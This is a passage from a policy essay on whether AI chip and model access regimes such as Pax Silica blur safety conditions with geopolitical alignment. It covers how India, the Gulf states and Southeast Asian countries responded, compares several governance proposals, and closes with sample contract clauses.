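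The case for treating geopolitical alignment as part of safety is strongest for the club's own members. They chose to combine safety and alignment conditions, their voters can reject that choice, and they share the fear behind it. A government in Jakarta or Brasília that doesn't share the fear has less reason to accept alignment as part of safety. It might accept the testing rules and treat the rest as merely what it must do to buy American chips.

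### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how a rule can attract both idealists and profiteers. His example was laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could accept support from the bootleggers while talking only about morality.

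The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), accusing large AI companies of using other people's safety fears to gain protection from competition. In an AI club, the Baptists might be researchers who worry about dangerous models, and the bootleggers might be cloud companies that would like fewer Chinese competitors.

Researchers who worry about cyberattacks and companies that want protection from competition may both support a rule, but they want different ones. The researchers want every powerful model tested. The companies prefer a ban on Chinese vendors, because a universal test would cost them money and their own products might fail it. If the companies have more influence over the drafting, the club may ban Chinese vendors and present the ban as a defense against cyberattacks.

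Blurred conditions mainly damage the credibility of people who support restrictions for safety reasons. When safety researchers endorse a ban that enriches their own country's companies, foreign officials have reason to discount what those researchers say next, even if it is true and the researchers gain nothing from it.

However, a company that stands to gain from a rule didn't necessarily ask for it. Ericsson stood to gain when Sweden banned Huawei in October 2020, but its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, lobbied Sweden's trade minister against the ban because he feared for the company's sales in China, which then fell sharply. A self-interested supporter doesn't make a rule bad, either. Closing bars on Sundays could reduce drunkenness even if it also made bootleggers rich.

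### Beijing's objection and Washington's refusal

China's official argument is mostly about participation and equal treatment. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI".

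At a WTO meeting in June 2026, Chinese officials called the provisions on countries of concern and "non-technical risks" in the EU's proposed laws arbitrary, and asked the EU to remove or substantially change them. Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) reports the accusation that the EU was using cybersecurity as a pretext. The following month, a spokesperson for China's trade promotion council said the measures went beyond what security required and asked for rules based on "technology neutrality and performance-oriented principles", according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026).

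Taken at face value, that is a request for origin-neutral tests, and it is the most useful part of the Chinese position. It is less persuasive because China does not follow the principle itself. Chinese authorities have told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, which excludes foreign chips however well they perform. China also defines national security broadly. Xi Jinping's "holistic" view of it covered 11 fields when he announced it in 2014, including culture and ecology, and Chinese officials have since added others, such as space, the deep sea and AI. Other governments can still agree with the principle without trusting the Chinese government.

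At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the US rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued for cooperation between sovereign nations instead. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or had come under the influence of Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for surveillance.

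On this view, a club gets its legitimacy from the consent of each government that signs a deal. The argument has some force, since no state has to buy American chips and a country that sells something can normally set terms. It is weaker where buyers have few alternatives. Two countries hold most of the computing power behind frontier AI, so a government that dislikes the terms can't turn to another seller as easily as it could in the market for cars.

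Consent also doesn't explain why American rules apply to people who signed nothing, such as the German company that may need an American licence to rent out its own chips in Frankfurt. A German official might fairly object that Washington refuses rules from bodies where it would have one vote among many, yet makes rules for Germany without giving it a vote. American officials can reply that they are only controlling American technology wherever it goes, which provides a legal basis for the rule but gives the German official no say in it.

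### Which claims rest on evidence

The best evidence that blurred criteria cause disputes about legitimacy comes from inside the EU. Friendly governments that broadly supported the law's aims questioned in writing who should decide, by what method and with what legal power. Such disputes therefore aren't confined to China and its partners. These governments also had commercial reasons to resist, however, and the documents are not enough to tell how much of their resistance came from principle.

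There is less evidence about what outsiders believe. The Non-Aligned Movement and the Chinese government have complained about the rules for years in official statements, but a government that wants cheaper access to technology has good reason to call them unfair whatever it privately believes. A researcher might measure belief by interviewing procurement officials in several nonaligned states, or by offering them contracts that differ only in the stated reason for excluding a vendor.

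The prediction that blurring will make states reject an AI club therefore rests mainly on imperfect analogies. Inspectors can't count downloaded copies of a model the way they count fuel rods. China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, but it is the main target of the American AI rules. A ministry can replace a model in weeks, whereas 5G equipment stays in a network for years.

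How much a club needs willing acceptance depends partly on whether buyers can go elsewhere. A state that disliked the nuclear suppliers' terms in 1980 had few other places to buy a reactor, but a ministry that dislikes an American club's terms today can download a Chinese model the same day. A club that controls access to models therefore probably needs more willing acceptance than the nuclear group did. A club that controls the most advanced chips needs less, as long as buyers can't get similar ones elsewhere.

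## How nonaligned states respond

A government can doubt a club's reasons and still join to get chips, because a club's appeal depends on whether membership leaves the country better off. India shows that a club can appeal to a country even when its legitimacy is in doubt. The Indian government signed American-led declarations on AI supply chains in February and November 2026. Between the two signings, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and Indian commentators debated whether the country should depend on American AI at all.

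### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Both declarations belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. It began in Washington on 12 December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *India Joins Pax Silica* (India's World) lists ten, adding Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), probably because it includes governments that signed a little later. The EU signed in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and by August there were 25 signatories.

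The declaration isn't binding. It lists what its signatories "seek", "endeavor" and "intend" to do, and contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties. There are at least two versions. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the December 2025 version, and the Lithuanian government has posted another *Pax Silica Declaration* with milder wording.

| Subject | December 2025 version | Version posted by Lithuania |
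| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive technology and infrastructure | Protect them from undue control "by countries or entities of concern" | Protect them from undue control |
| Networks and data centres | Build "only" trusted ones, free from control by countries of concern | Build trusted ones |
| Dependence on suppliers | Reduce "coercive" dependencies | Reduce "excessive" dependencies |
| Industrial overcapacity | Protect investors from overcapacity that is "state-backed" | Protect investors from overcapacity |
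| Tests or human oversight of AI systems | None | None |

The first version contains a loose geopolitical alignment condition. A government that took it seriously would keep Chinese companies out of its data centres, but nobody would check whether it did. The second version almost drops the condition, probably because milder wording made it easier for more governments to sign. A Lithuanian or Indian diplomat could now defend the text in Beijing as a statement about resilience.

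Neither version contains a safety condition. The closest is a statement that "trustworthy systems are essential" to security and prosperity, but the signatories don't say how anyone would measure trustworthiness. They also promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, but don't define "trusted partners".

In June 2026, 35 countries signed a companion document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which emphasises growth rather than safety rules. The signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" that lets builders test, deploy and scale AI. "Test" here means trying out products, not checking them for dangerous capabilities. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Signatories can still pass their own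 safety laws, but Pax Silica is not an AI safety club.

The benefits of membership are still fairly modest. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a trade programme worth up to $50 million that the State Department announced in August 2026. Officials want a digital platform that records where chips, servers and minerals come from, so that customs officers can clear them faster, and will try it first in Panama. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that such tracking could also help enforce export controls. He supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far. He also says that the second phase of the trade programme includes Indonesia, which hasn't joined Pax Silica. A state can therefore get some of the benefits without joining.

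The initiative became somewhat more specific on 15 November 2026, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes shared definitions of the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect, and five proposed working groups. The group on AI security and resilience could take up model testing, but the reported aims concern theft, hostile control and disruption. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that this declaration also creates no treaty obligations, tariffs or trade bans.

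Singapore was one of the ten, but signing the declaration as an "aligned partner" didn't exempt it from US chip controls. The next day, the US Commerce Department released the rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries.

### What India signed in February

India was absent from the December launch, and some Indians worried that the country had missed a chance to shape the chip trade. In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would get an invitation. On 20 February S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, signed the declaration in New Delhi, alongside an international AI summit.

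It is unclear which version he signed. The Quint, an Indian news site, reported at the time that the alliance would protect technology from "countries of concern". That suggests he signed the December wording, but a reporter could have taken the phrase from the original text.

India and the United States also issued a bilateral statement, reproduced in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026). The two governments wrote that they wanted to move beyond a "paralysis of fear" about AI, and that failing to lead in AI was a significant risk for the free world. They planned to cooperate on data centres and on access to computing power and processors. They set no requirement to meet safety conditions or to remove a Chinese supplier.

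So India accepted only a policy direction that it could later reinterpret, in return for a better chance of getting chips and investment. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) explains why this appealed to India. Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, India had been outside the most favoured group of countries and would have needed licences for advanced chips. Pax Silica instead offered access to trusted partners, with no licensing terms "yet".

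India also had motives unrelated to AI. It signed the pact weeks after agreeing with the United States on an interim deal to reduce tariffs (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) treated the signing as a sign that the two countries were repairing relations after a turbulent year. An expert quoted in Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* saw a chance for India to help shape the global AI order. Indian officials could have signed for any of these reasons without believing that American rules are fair.

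Excluding Chinese vendors is also easier for India than it would be for many other states, because India has already excluded some. After deadly border clashes with China in 2020, it banned TikTok and left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials. Bhandari expects that if India bans Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, it will likewise do so for its own reasons and not at Washington's request.

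India has been more relaxed about Chinese models that it can run itself. In January 2025 its IT minister said that the government would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. At about the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek for official work, because both put confidential documents at risk. This rule was close to origin-neutral, since it treated an American and a Chinese service alike.

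### The argument over strategic autonomy

"Strategic autonomy" is the Indian term for keeping enough freedom to disagree with any partner. India's World warns that Pax Silica could add export controls or technology-sharing rules that strain India's relations with non-members. It also says India could end up with low-value work, such as packaging and assembling chips, and exchange one dependence for another.

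But staying outside would leave India exposed to China. India's World estimates that China refines nearly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, while India refines less than 2 per cent of the critical minerals it uses. Chinese export restrictions have already interrupted India's supply of rare-earth magnets and hurt Indian car and electronics makers. From an Indian minister's point of view, either power could impose a cut-off.

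In March 2026 Bhandari urged Washington to assure buyers that it would not arbitrarily withdraw American technology once they had adopted it. The order barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came that June.

India was Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Within two days of the shutdown, there were proposals for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and calls to use open-source and Chinese models. In July, Bhandari (2026) argued in *Build, Not Buy* that India should stop asking only what it could build on other countries' infrastructure.

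*Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, proposes a less expensive answer, which is to run Chinese open-weight models on Indian hardware. This may leave India with more control, despite the two countries' rivalry, because a bank that builds its work around Claude or ChatGPT sends every query to a company under American jurisdiction. The article adds that the Chinese models cost a fraction of American ones and trail the frontier by roughly eight months. Its argument is sound on withdrawal of access and surveillance, but weaker on hidden faults and hardware. Bhandari notes that India's public computing programme runs on Nvidia and Google chips, so a ministry that replaces Claude with a Chinese model still depends on the United States for hardware.

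Later columns in the Indian press broadened the complaint to tariffs and visas. *Modi's great game* (2026) accepts that India needs American technology but argues that a partnership that can't survive disagreement is "a hierarchy disguised as friendship". *India seeks a partner, not bully* (2026) warns that American pressure will lead India to hedge by building closer ties with Europe and cautiously improving relations with Beijing. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) calls membership of Pax Silica a new dilemma.

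The Indian government reacted more calmly than these commentators. It stayed in Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration five months after the cut-off. Murali Nair, in *EU-India Cooperation*, reports that India also expanded its domestic semiconductor programme in July 2026, from about $8 billion to about $13.5 billion. He describes the goal as having fewer single points of failure, not self-sufficiency. On this reading, the government kept the benefits of Pax Silica while partly protecting itself against their loss, rather than choosing between membership and independence.

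### Why the Gulf states accepted more

The UAE and Qatar have gone further than India. Abu Dhabi's G42 gave up Chinese hardware and investments, and Qatar accepted security terms for up to 300,000 chips. Both governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

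The Gulf states' circumstances make the bargain easier. A few large state-backed companies buy most of the region's chips, so American inspectors have few companies to check and the government can order compliance. These states also have money to invest in the United States, and they rely on American military protection. In June 2026, months after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, the American under secretary of state Jacob Helberg praised the UAE's courage in a "trying time" while discussing a joint AI partnership, as The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports. A government in that position has strong reasons to accept American terms that it would reject from a mere supplier.

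Even so, the UAE didn't give up all Chinese technology. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. The UAE had accepted the American position on Chinese hardware, which could expose Nvidia's chips through an update or a hidden connection, but it kept using Chinese software that it could run and modify itself. This distinction is sensible on security grounds, though it probably also reflects what Washington was willing to enforce.

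### Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil

Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which need licences for advanced chips because of diversion risk, have less to bargain with. Malaysia shows how awkward it can be to buy from both the United States and China. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install AI servers running on Huawei's Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation. In July the trade ministry began requiring anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips from Malaysia to get a permit and give 30 days' notice.

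That permit was the kind of conduct rule Washington says it wants, but the Commerce Department still listed Malaysia sixteen months later. American officials may have thought enforcement was too weak, but to Malaysia's government it could easily look as though cooperation had earned nothing. Malaysia would also lose more than Qatar by turning Chinese customers away, because data centres in its southern state of Johor rent a lot of capacity to companies such as ByteDance. Malaysia would rather work with both powers than choose between them, a position Elina Noor, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, sums up as "and" rather than "or".

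The United States is courting Indonesia and restricting it at the same time. Indonesia has a place in the second phase of the American trade programme, but Indonesian authorities also raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request.

Brazil has put more emphasis on rules that every country helps to write. When it chaired BRICS in July 2025, the group's leaders issued a statement calling for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. Brazil also has a national AI plan worth about 23 billion reais over four years. In December 2025 TikTok announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais in a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Such a large project by a Chinese-owned company might help explain why American officials consider Brazil a diversion risk, but they haven't given this as a reason, and their rule exempts commercial recommender systems like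 TikTok's.

Public objections can also have little to do with China. The Philippines is a US treaty ally, not a nonaligned state, but *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes mass protests there against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A club can lose support because of what it builds on people's land, whatever its members think of its vendor rules.

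Surveys offer only indirect evidence. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, business people and others across South-East Asia whether their region should side with China or the United States if it had to choose. A narrow majority picked China in 2024 and the United States in 2025, though about seven in ten respondents in Indonesia and Malaysia picked China in 2025. The question isn't about AI, and it requires a choice that these governments work hard to avoid. Still, the results suggest that Indonesia would resist a demand to drop Chinese vendors more than India would.

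### What China offers

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials said they were considering Shanghai for its headquarters. They said it would be open to all countries, help poorer ones benefit from AI, and coordinate rules. China had some support to build on, since more than 140 countries had co-sponsored its 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries with AI.

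The proposal didn't call for members to stop buying American chips, and it didn't make safety tests a condition of getting Chinese technology. This is its main attraction for a state that wants to avoid choosing sides, and Chinese media emphasize the contrast with the San Francisco Declaration. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the declaration's signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

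China's most useful offer is its open-weight models, which don't depend on the new organisation and which any ministry can download without making a political promise. Chinese chips are harder to get. Bhandari points out that American export controls have left Chinese companies short of chipmaking equipment, so China uses most of the chips it can produce and has few to spare for buyers such as India. A state that turned down American chips could not count on Huawei for an equivalent supply.

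China also sets conditions, though it tends to reveal them after a government has violated them. Governments with diplomatic relations with China must not recognise Taiwan as a separate state. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, Chinese customs blocked most Lithuanian goods. In April 2025, China's commerce ministry warned other governments against making trade deals with Washington at China's expense. That October, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States under which it would match some American import restrictions on other countries for shared security reasons. The ministry told Malaysia that it had grave concerns about the agreement.

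The United States and China both attach geopolitical alignment conditions to AI access. The American conditions are mostly in published rules that buyers can read in advance, although the June order showed that Washington can also impose them by letter in an afternoon. China's are usually unwritten, so a buyer has more freedom when it signs but less idea of what China might later punish.

### When joining stops paying

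A simple calculation shows how these considerations can combine. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a state is deciding whether to join a club that requires it to drop its Chinese vendors:

- Access to the club's chips and models is worth 100.
- Dropping Chinese vendors costs 40.
- A later cut-off costs 150 in broken services and emergency replacements, and the state also loses the access.
- The best alternative outside the club is worth 30.

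If the chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent, the state has a 90 per cent chance of keeping access worth 100, so the expected value of access is 90. The state then subtracts 40 for the vendors and 15 for the expected damage (10 per cent of 150), leaving 35.

| Chance of a cut-off | Expected value of access | Cost of dropping vendors | Expected damage | Value of joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
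| 10% | 90 | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| 12% | 88 | 40 | 18 | 30 |
| 15% | 85 | 40 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

If *p* is the chance of a cut-off, joining is worth 60 − 250*p*. At a 10 per cent chance, joining is worth 35 and beats the alternative, which is worth 30. At 15 per cent, joining is worth only 22.5, so the state should stay out. The two options are equally good at 12 per cent.

A government could hardly tell a 10 per cent risk from a 15 per cent one. The June order is a single case, and Fable 5 became available again after about three weeks. Officials could reasonably treat the order as a freak accident or as a warning, and so reach opposite decisions.

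Legitimacy also affects the club's appeal through *p*. A state that knows exactly which conduct would lead to a cut-off can avoid that conduct, and so reduce *p*. If the club doesn't clearly separate safety from allegiance, the state can't tell which conduct to avoid and has to assume a higher risk. This can keep the state out even if its officials have no moral objection to the club.

Changing the other numbers helps explain what some of these governments did. If joining doesn't require dropping Chinese vendors, the loss of 40 disappears and joining is worthwhile up to a 28 per cent chance of a cut-off. India is roughly in this position, since it signed a non-binding text and kept its options open. If a state has to drop the vendors but keeps a backup, such as an open-weight model on its own servers, the damage from a cut-off might fall from 150 to 50. That would raise the limit from 12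 to 20 per cent, before counting the cost of the backup. Spending on domestic AI can therefore make a government more willing to join an American club, though commentators sometimes treat the two as opposites.

The calculation treats joining as one decision, but states can usually join for chips and stay out for models. It also assumes that the alternative is safe, although China could cut off supplies too. Finally, it omits military protection, which may matter more to the UAE than everything in the table.

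### Reasons, reliability or price

After June, Indian critics mostly complained that Washington could take the technology away. Few dwelt on whether Washington had been honest about the safeguard weakness. This suggests that fear of losing access influences states more than unclear reasons for restrictions do, at least directly. Price also matters, since the same critics praised Chinese models for being cheap, and India joined Pax Silica just after a tariff deal.

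Price and fear of being cut off are hard to separate as motives because Chinese open-weight models are cheap and nobody can withdraw them. A ministry that moves from Claude to Kimi could be responding to either. American open-weight models help distinguish the two motives, because a ministry can also run them on its own servers. If buyers who leave American online services choose American and Chinese open weights about equally when cost and quality are similar, they were probably worried about cut-offs. If they move to whichever service is cheapest, including ones that a foreign company can withdraw, price explains more.

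A delivered chip keeps working after a diplomatic quarrel, though replacements and software updates may stop, while access to a model on a foreign server can be cut off within hours. States that fear cut-offs should therefore accept American terms for chips more readily than for online models. The record so far roughly fits this prediction. Gulf governments have signed chip agreements, and Indian critics have directed most of their anger at a model. But these are only a few cases, and the Gulf states had other reasons to sign.

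The effect of the reasons themselves is the hardest to detect. The number of Pax Silica signatories rose from seven to about 25 as the text was softened and its references to countries of concern disappeared, but Washington was also offering trade deals and new projects during those months, so the wording can't explain the whole increase. Singapore may provide a cleaner test. If American officials publish what it must do to leave the diversion list, and Singaporean companies then plan more purchases of American chips before any restriction has changed, clearer reasons will have made a difference. If those companies wait until licences become easier to get, they were responding to access.

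## Writing conditions that keep safety and alignment apart

States such as Singapore will get clearer reasons only if officials write those reasons into the conditions. Several authors and governments have proposed general systems for conditional access or common safety rules. The proposals differ in what a state must do to qualify, who judges it, and whether it could qualify without joining the American side.

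### Five proposals

The proposal that asks least about a buyer's politics comes from Brazil. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, suggests that chipmakers build tamper-resistant modules into their chips and get wider access to export markets in return. The safeguards would travel with the chip, so it would matter less which country bought it. The modules would enforce three rules at first:

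- Chips log every training run above a set amount of computing power, and sign the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
- The most capable models run only on registered machines, which makes secret copies harder to use.
- Chips check in regularly with a licensing authority. If a data centre misses a check-in, its chips lose some of their abilities but don't shut down.

A data centre in Jakarta or Shanghai could follow all three. Regional authorities, set up under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, would check compliance and handle disputes. An operator that broke the rules would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring, and would lose its certification only if it kept breaking them.

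The obstacles are both technical and political. Chips without the modules will stay in use for years, and most existing hardware that protects computation from tampering works on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. A government that can restrict chips remotely could also use that power against a commercial rival or a disobedient buyer. Santana Gomes cites researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could put off even allied countries.

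*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that puts the condition on the state instead of the chip. A state could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if it regulated frontier AI to the standards of a new international agency. Belfield models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only under international safeguards. The condition should remain effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state couldn't avoid it for long by stockpiling them.

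The standards would not consider a state's geopolitical alignment, so China could in principle qualify. Belfield points out that this would give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which export controls don't. But the agency would only help to monitor compliance. If a state that had lost access complied again, the participating states would "reassess" it, and the United States and its chipmaking allies matter most among them. They could readmit a friendly state early and keep a rival waiting, much as the nuclear suppliers made an exception for India. An agreement that bound exporters to accept the agency's finding would prevent this. Belfield accepts that critics may call the arrangement an unfair hierarchy, as they do the nuclear treaty.

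The coalition of democracies proposed in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* would use "digital border measures" to keep out AI agents that lacked a safety certificate. To make checking easier, vendors would supply cryptographic receipts, signed records showing which version of a model did the work and that nobody has changed the logs. A Chinese vendor could produce these as easily as a French one. However, a receipt doesn't show whether the model is safe, so somebody still has to certify it, and the proposal doesn't specify who. Only democracies would write the standards, so Brazil and Indonesia could take part, but Vietnam and Qatar could only comply.

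In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a democratic coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate safety rules, reject AI-powered repression and help defend each other. The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually admit less aligned countries that met its standards.

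That last provision gives good conduct some weight, but the standards seem to include the coalition's foreign policy. India, which has long avoided military alliances, could pass every model test and still be unable to accept mutual defence or a common policy of denying chips to China. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticises the plan for walling democracies off from autocracies. Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, would reply that AI could decide military power and entrench dictatorships, so who controls it is a safety question.

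His proposals for American law in the same essay are much closer to a pure safety condition. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for these dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

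By the autumn, Amodei was keeping safety and geopolitics further apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments too, as far as anyone could verify compliance. The November update, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), restates this as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". It also welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps suggest that the two governments can discuss safety without settling their dispute over chips. The drawback is that China would get no chips for complying, whereas it might under Belfield's agreement.

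The update also sets out principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. His concern probably stems partly from the June order against his own company.

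Britain is trying to get states on both sides to agree on common principles. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that nations should rally behind one core principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says the government wants this agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law.

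The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, and none of the reported elements of Britain's proposed AI deal depends on a vendor's nationality. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of the five countries that now need American licences because of diversion risk, aren't members. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Britain is pitching itself as an honest broker. Beijing may doubt this, since Britain was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs both the United States and China, but Washington has already rejected centralised global governance of AI.

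The compact would also not supply chips to anyone. That makes it easier for a nonaligned state to accept, but leaves Britain with little to offer a state that refuses. The compact could still be useful to access regimes if they adopted its safety checks instead of writing their own.

| Proposal | What a state must do | Who judges | Could a nonaligned state qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-conditioned chip exports | Use chips that log training runs and check in | Regional authorities | Yes |
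| Secure Chips Agreement | Regulate frontier AI to an international standard | An agency monitors; participating states can reassess | Yes, if they follow the agency's findings |
| Market coalition | Have its vendors certify their AI agents | Not specified | Yes as a seller; only democracies as members |
| Amodei's coalition | Meet safety standards, deny chips to adversaries, join in mutual defence | Presumably existing members | Probably not while staying nonaligned |
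| Manchester Compact | Accept common principles | Still to be negotiated | Yes, but it gets no chips |

### Tools for drafting a condition

Whichever system a government prefers, it can use the same drafting tools, and each deals with a different way of blurring safety and alignment.

An origin-neutral test stops officials from measuring only the vendors they already distrust. Besides a pass mark, the clause should specify the tasks, the settings and the number of attempts, and apply them to the version the buyer will run. American evaluators tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters and closed American models with them, so a rule that only required models to refuse 95 per cent of malicious requests would lead to disputes about which version counts. Any propaganda test should cover several governments.

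Bundling is easier to fix, by putting safety and security conditions in separate legal agreements. Kenya could then sign an agreement on model tests and decline one on removing Huawei equipment. The drafters would have to state that the benefits of the safety agreement, such as shared test results and warnings about dangerous models, don't depend on signing the security agreement. The United States could still require both for access to chips, but a government that signed only the safety agreement would know that it was denied chips because of its choice of equipment, not its safety record.

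Publishing the reasons for decisions helps address the problems of vague words such as "trusted" and undefined discretion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the June order as citing "undefined national security concerns", from which a foreign customer could not learn how to regain access. A useful statement of reasons includes the relevant clause, the facts and what would change the decision. For example, officials might tell a Brazilian cloud company that they refused it access because it couldn't identify the owners of some large customers, and that it may reapply once it can identify them. If nothing the company could do would change the decision, officials would have to say so, which would make it clear that they were applying an alignment condition.

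Even a neutral test can lose credibility if the tester also has to promote its own country's industry. A panel of British, Brazilian and Singaporean laboratories could run the same test separately and publish any disagreement. If each had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly failing a Chinese model, their errors were independent and exclusion required two failures, the chance of a wrong exclusion would fall from 20 to about 10 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if the laboratories shared a prejudice or used the same faulty benchmark. Developers may also resist giving foreign testers deep access to a closed model, because each extra tester adds a risk of leaks.

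A right of appeal helps when the published reason is wrong or isn't the real one. An independent reviewer can ask officials which clause they relied on and make them decide again if the facts don't fit it. Santana Gomes would let civil society organisations bring appeals too. Governments have accepted a similar review for sanctions. In 2009, after courts had criticised the lack of any remedy, the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal from its list of people linked to al-Qaida. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the sanctions committee agrees unanimously to keep it or the Council takes up the case.

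Requiring notice before a cut-off helps to distinguish a product recall from political pressure. A contract could let a vendor suspend a dangerous model immediately for all customers, but require 90 days' notice before it cut off only some of them. In an emergency, officials may need to restrict a model to a few users while they vet the rest, so the contract could allow that for 14 days. The November chip rule gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, so American officials evidently can accept notice periods. For chips with a remote off-switch, Santana Gomes suggests that a restriction should work only if several parties sign it cryptographically, similar to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one person's authorisation.

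An expiry date stops a condition from staying in force after its evidence is out of date. Evidence about vendors can change within a year, as the hijacking results for Chinese models did. Safety tests also become outdated. Amodei warns, from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, that unimportant requirements can take up 95 per cent of a company's compliance work while the biggest risks are left out. But an expiry date achieves little if renewal becomes automatic. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The expiry clause should therefore require officials to publish new evidence when they renew a condition.

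### A supplier ban, redrafted

Take the nonaligned state that ordered a data centre full of American chips and agreed to use no Chinese supplier. The original clause might read:

> The operator shall not buy any product or service from a Chinese-owned company.

A redraft would split it between two agreements. The safety agreement would read:

1. Before a model goes into service, two evaluators from different countries must test it for the dangerous capabilities listed in the annex. They must use the same tasks, settings and limits for every supplier.
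2. A supplier whose model fails will receive the results and may submit the model again.
3. The two governments must review the tests every 12 months.

The security exclusion would read:

1. The operator may not use a Chinese-owned company for network equipment, for remote maintenance of the chips, or for any AI service that the company runs on its own servers.
2. This clause excludes companies because of who owns them. It makes no finding that their products are unsafe.
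3. The reason for the clause is that the Chinese government could order such a company to copy data or interrupt a service.
4. A company may ask an independent reviewer to decide whether its product falls under paragraph 1.
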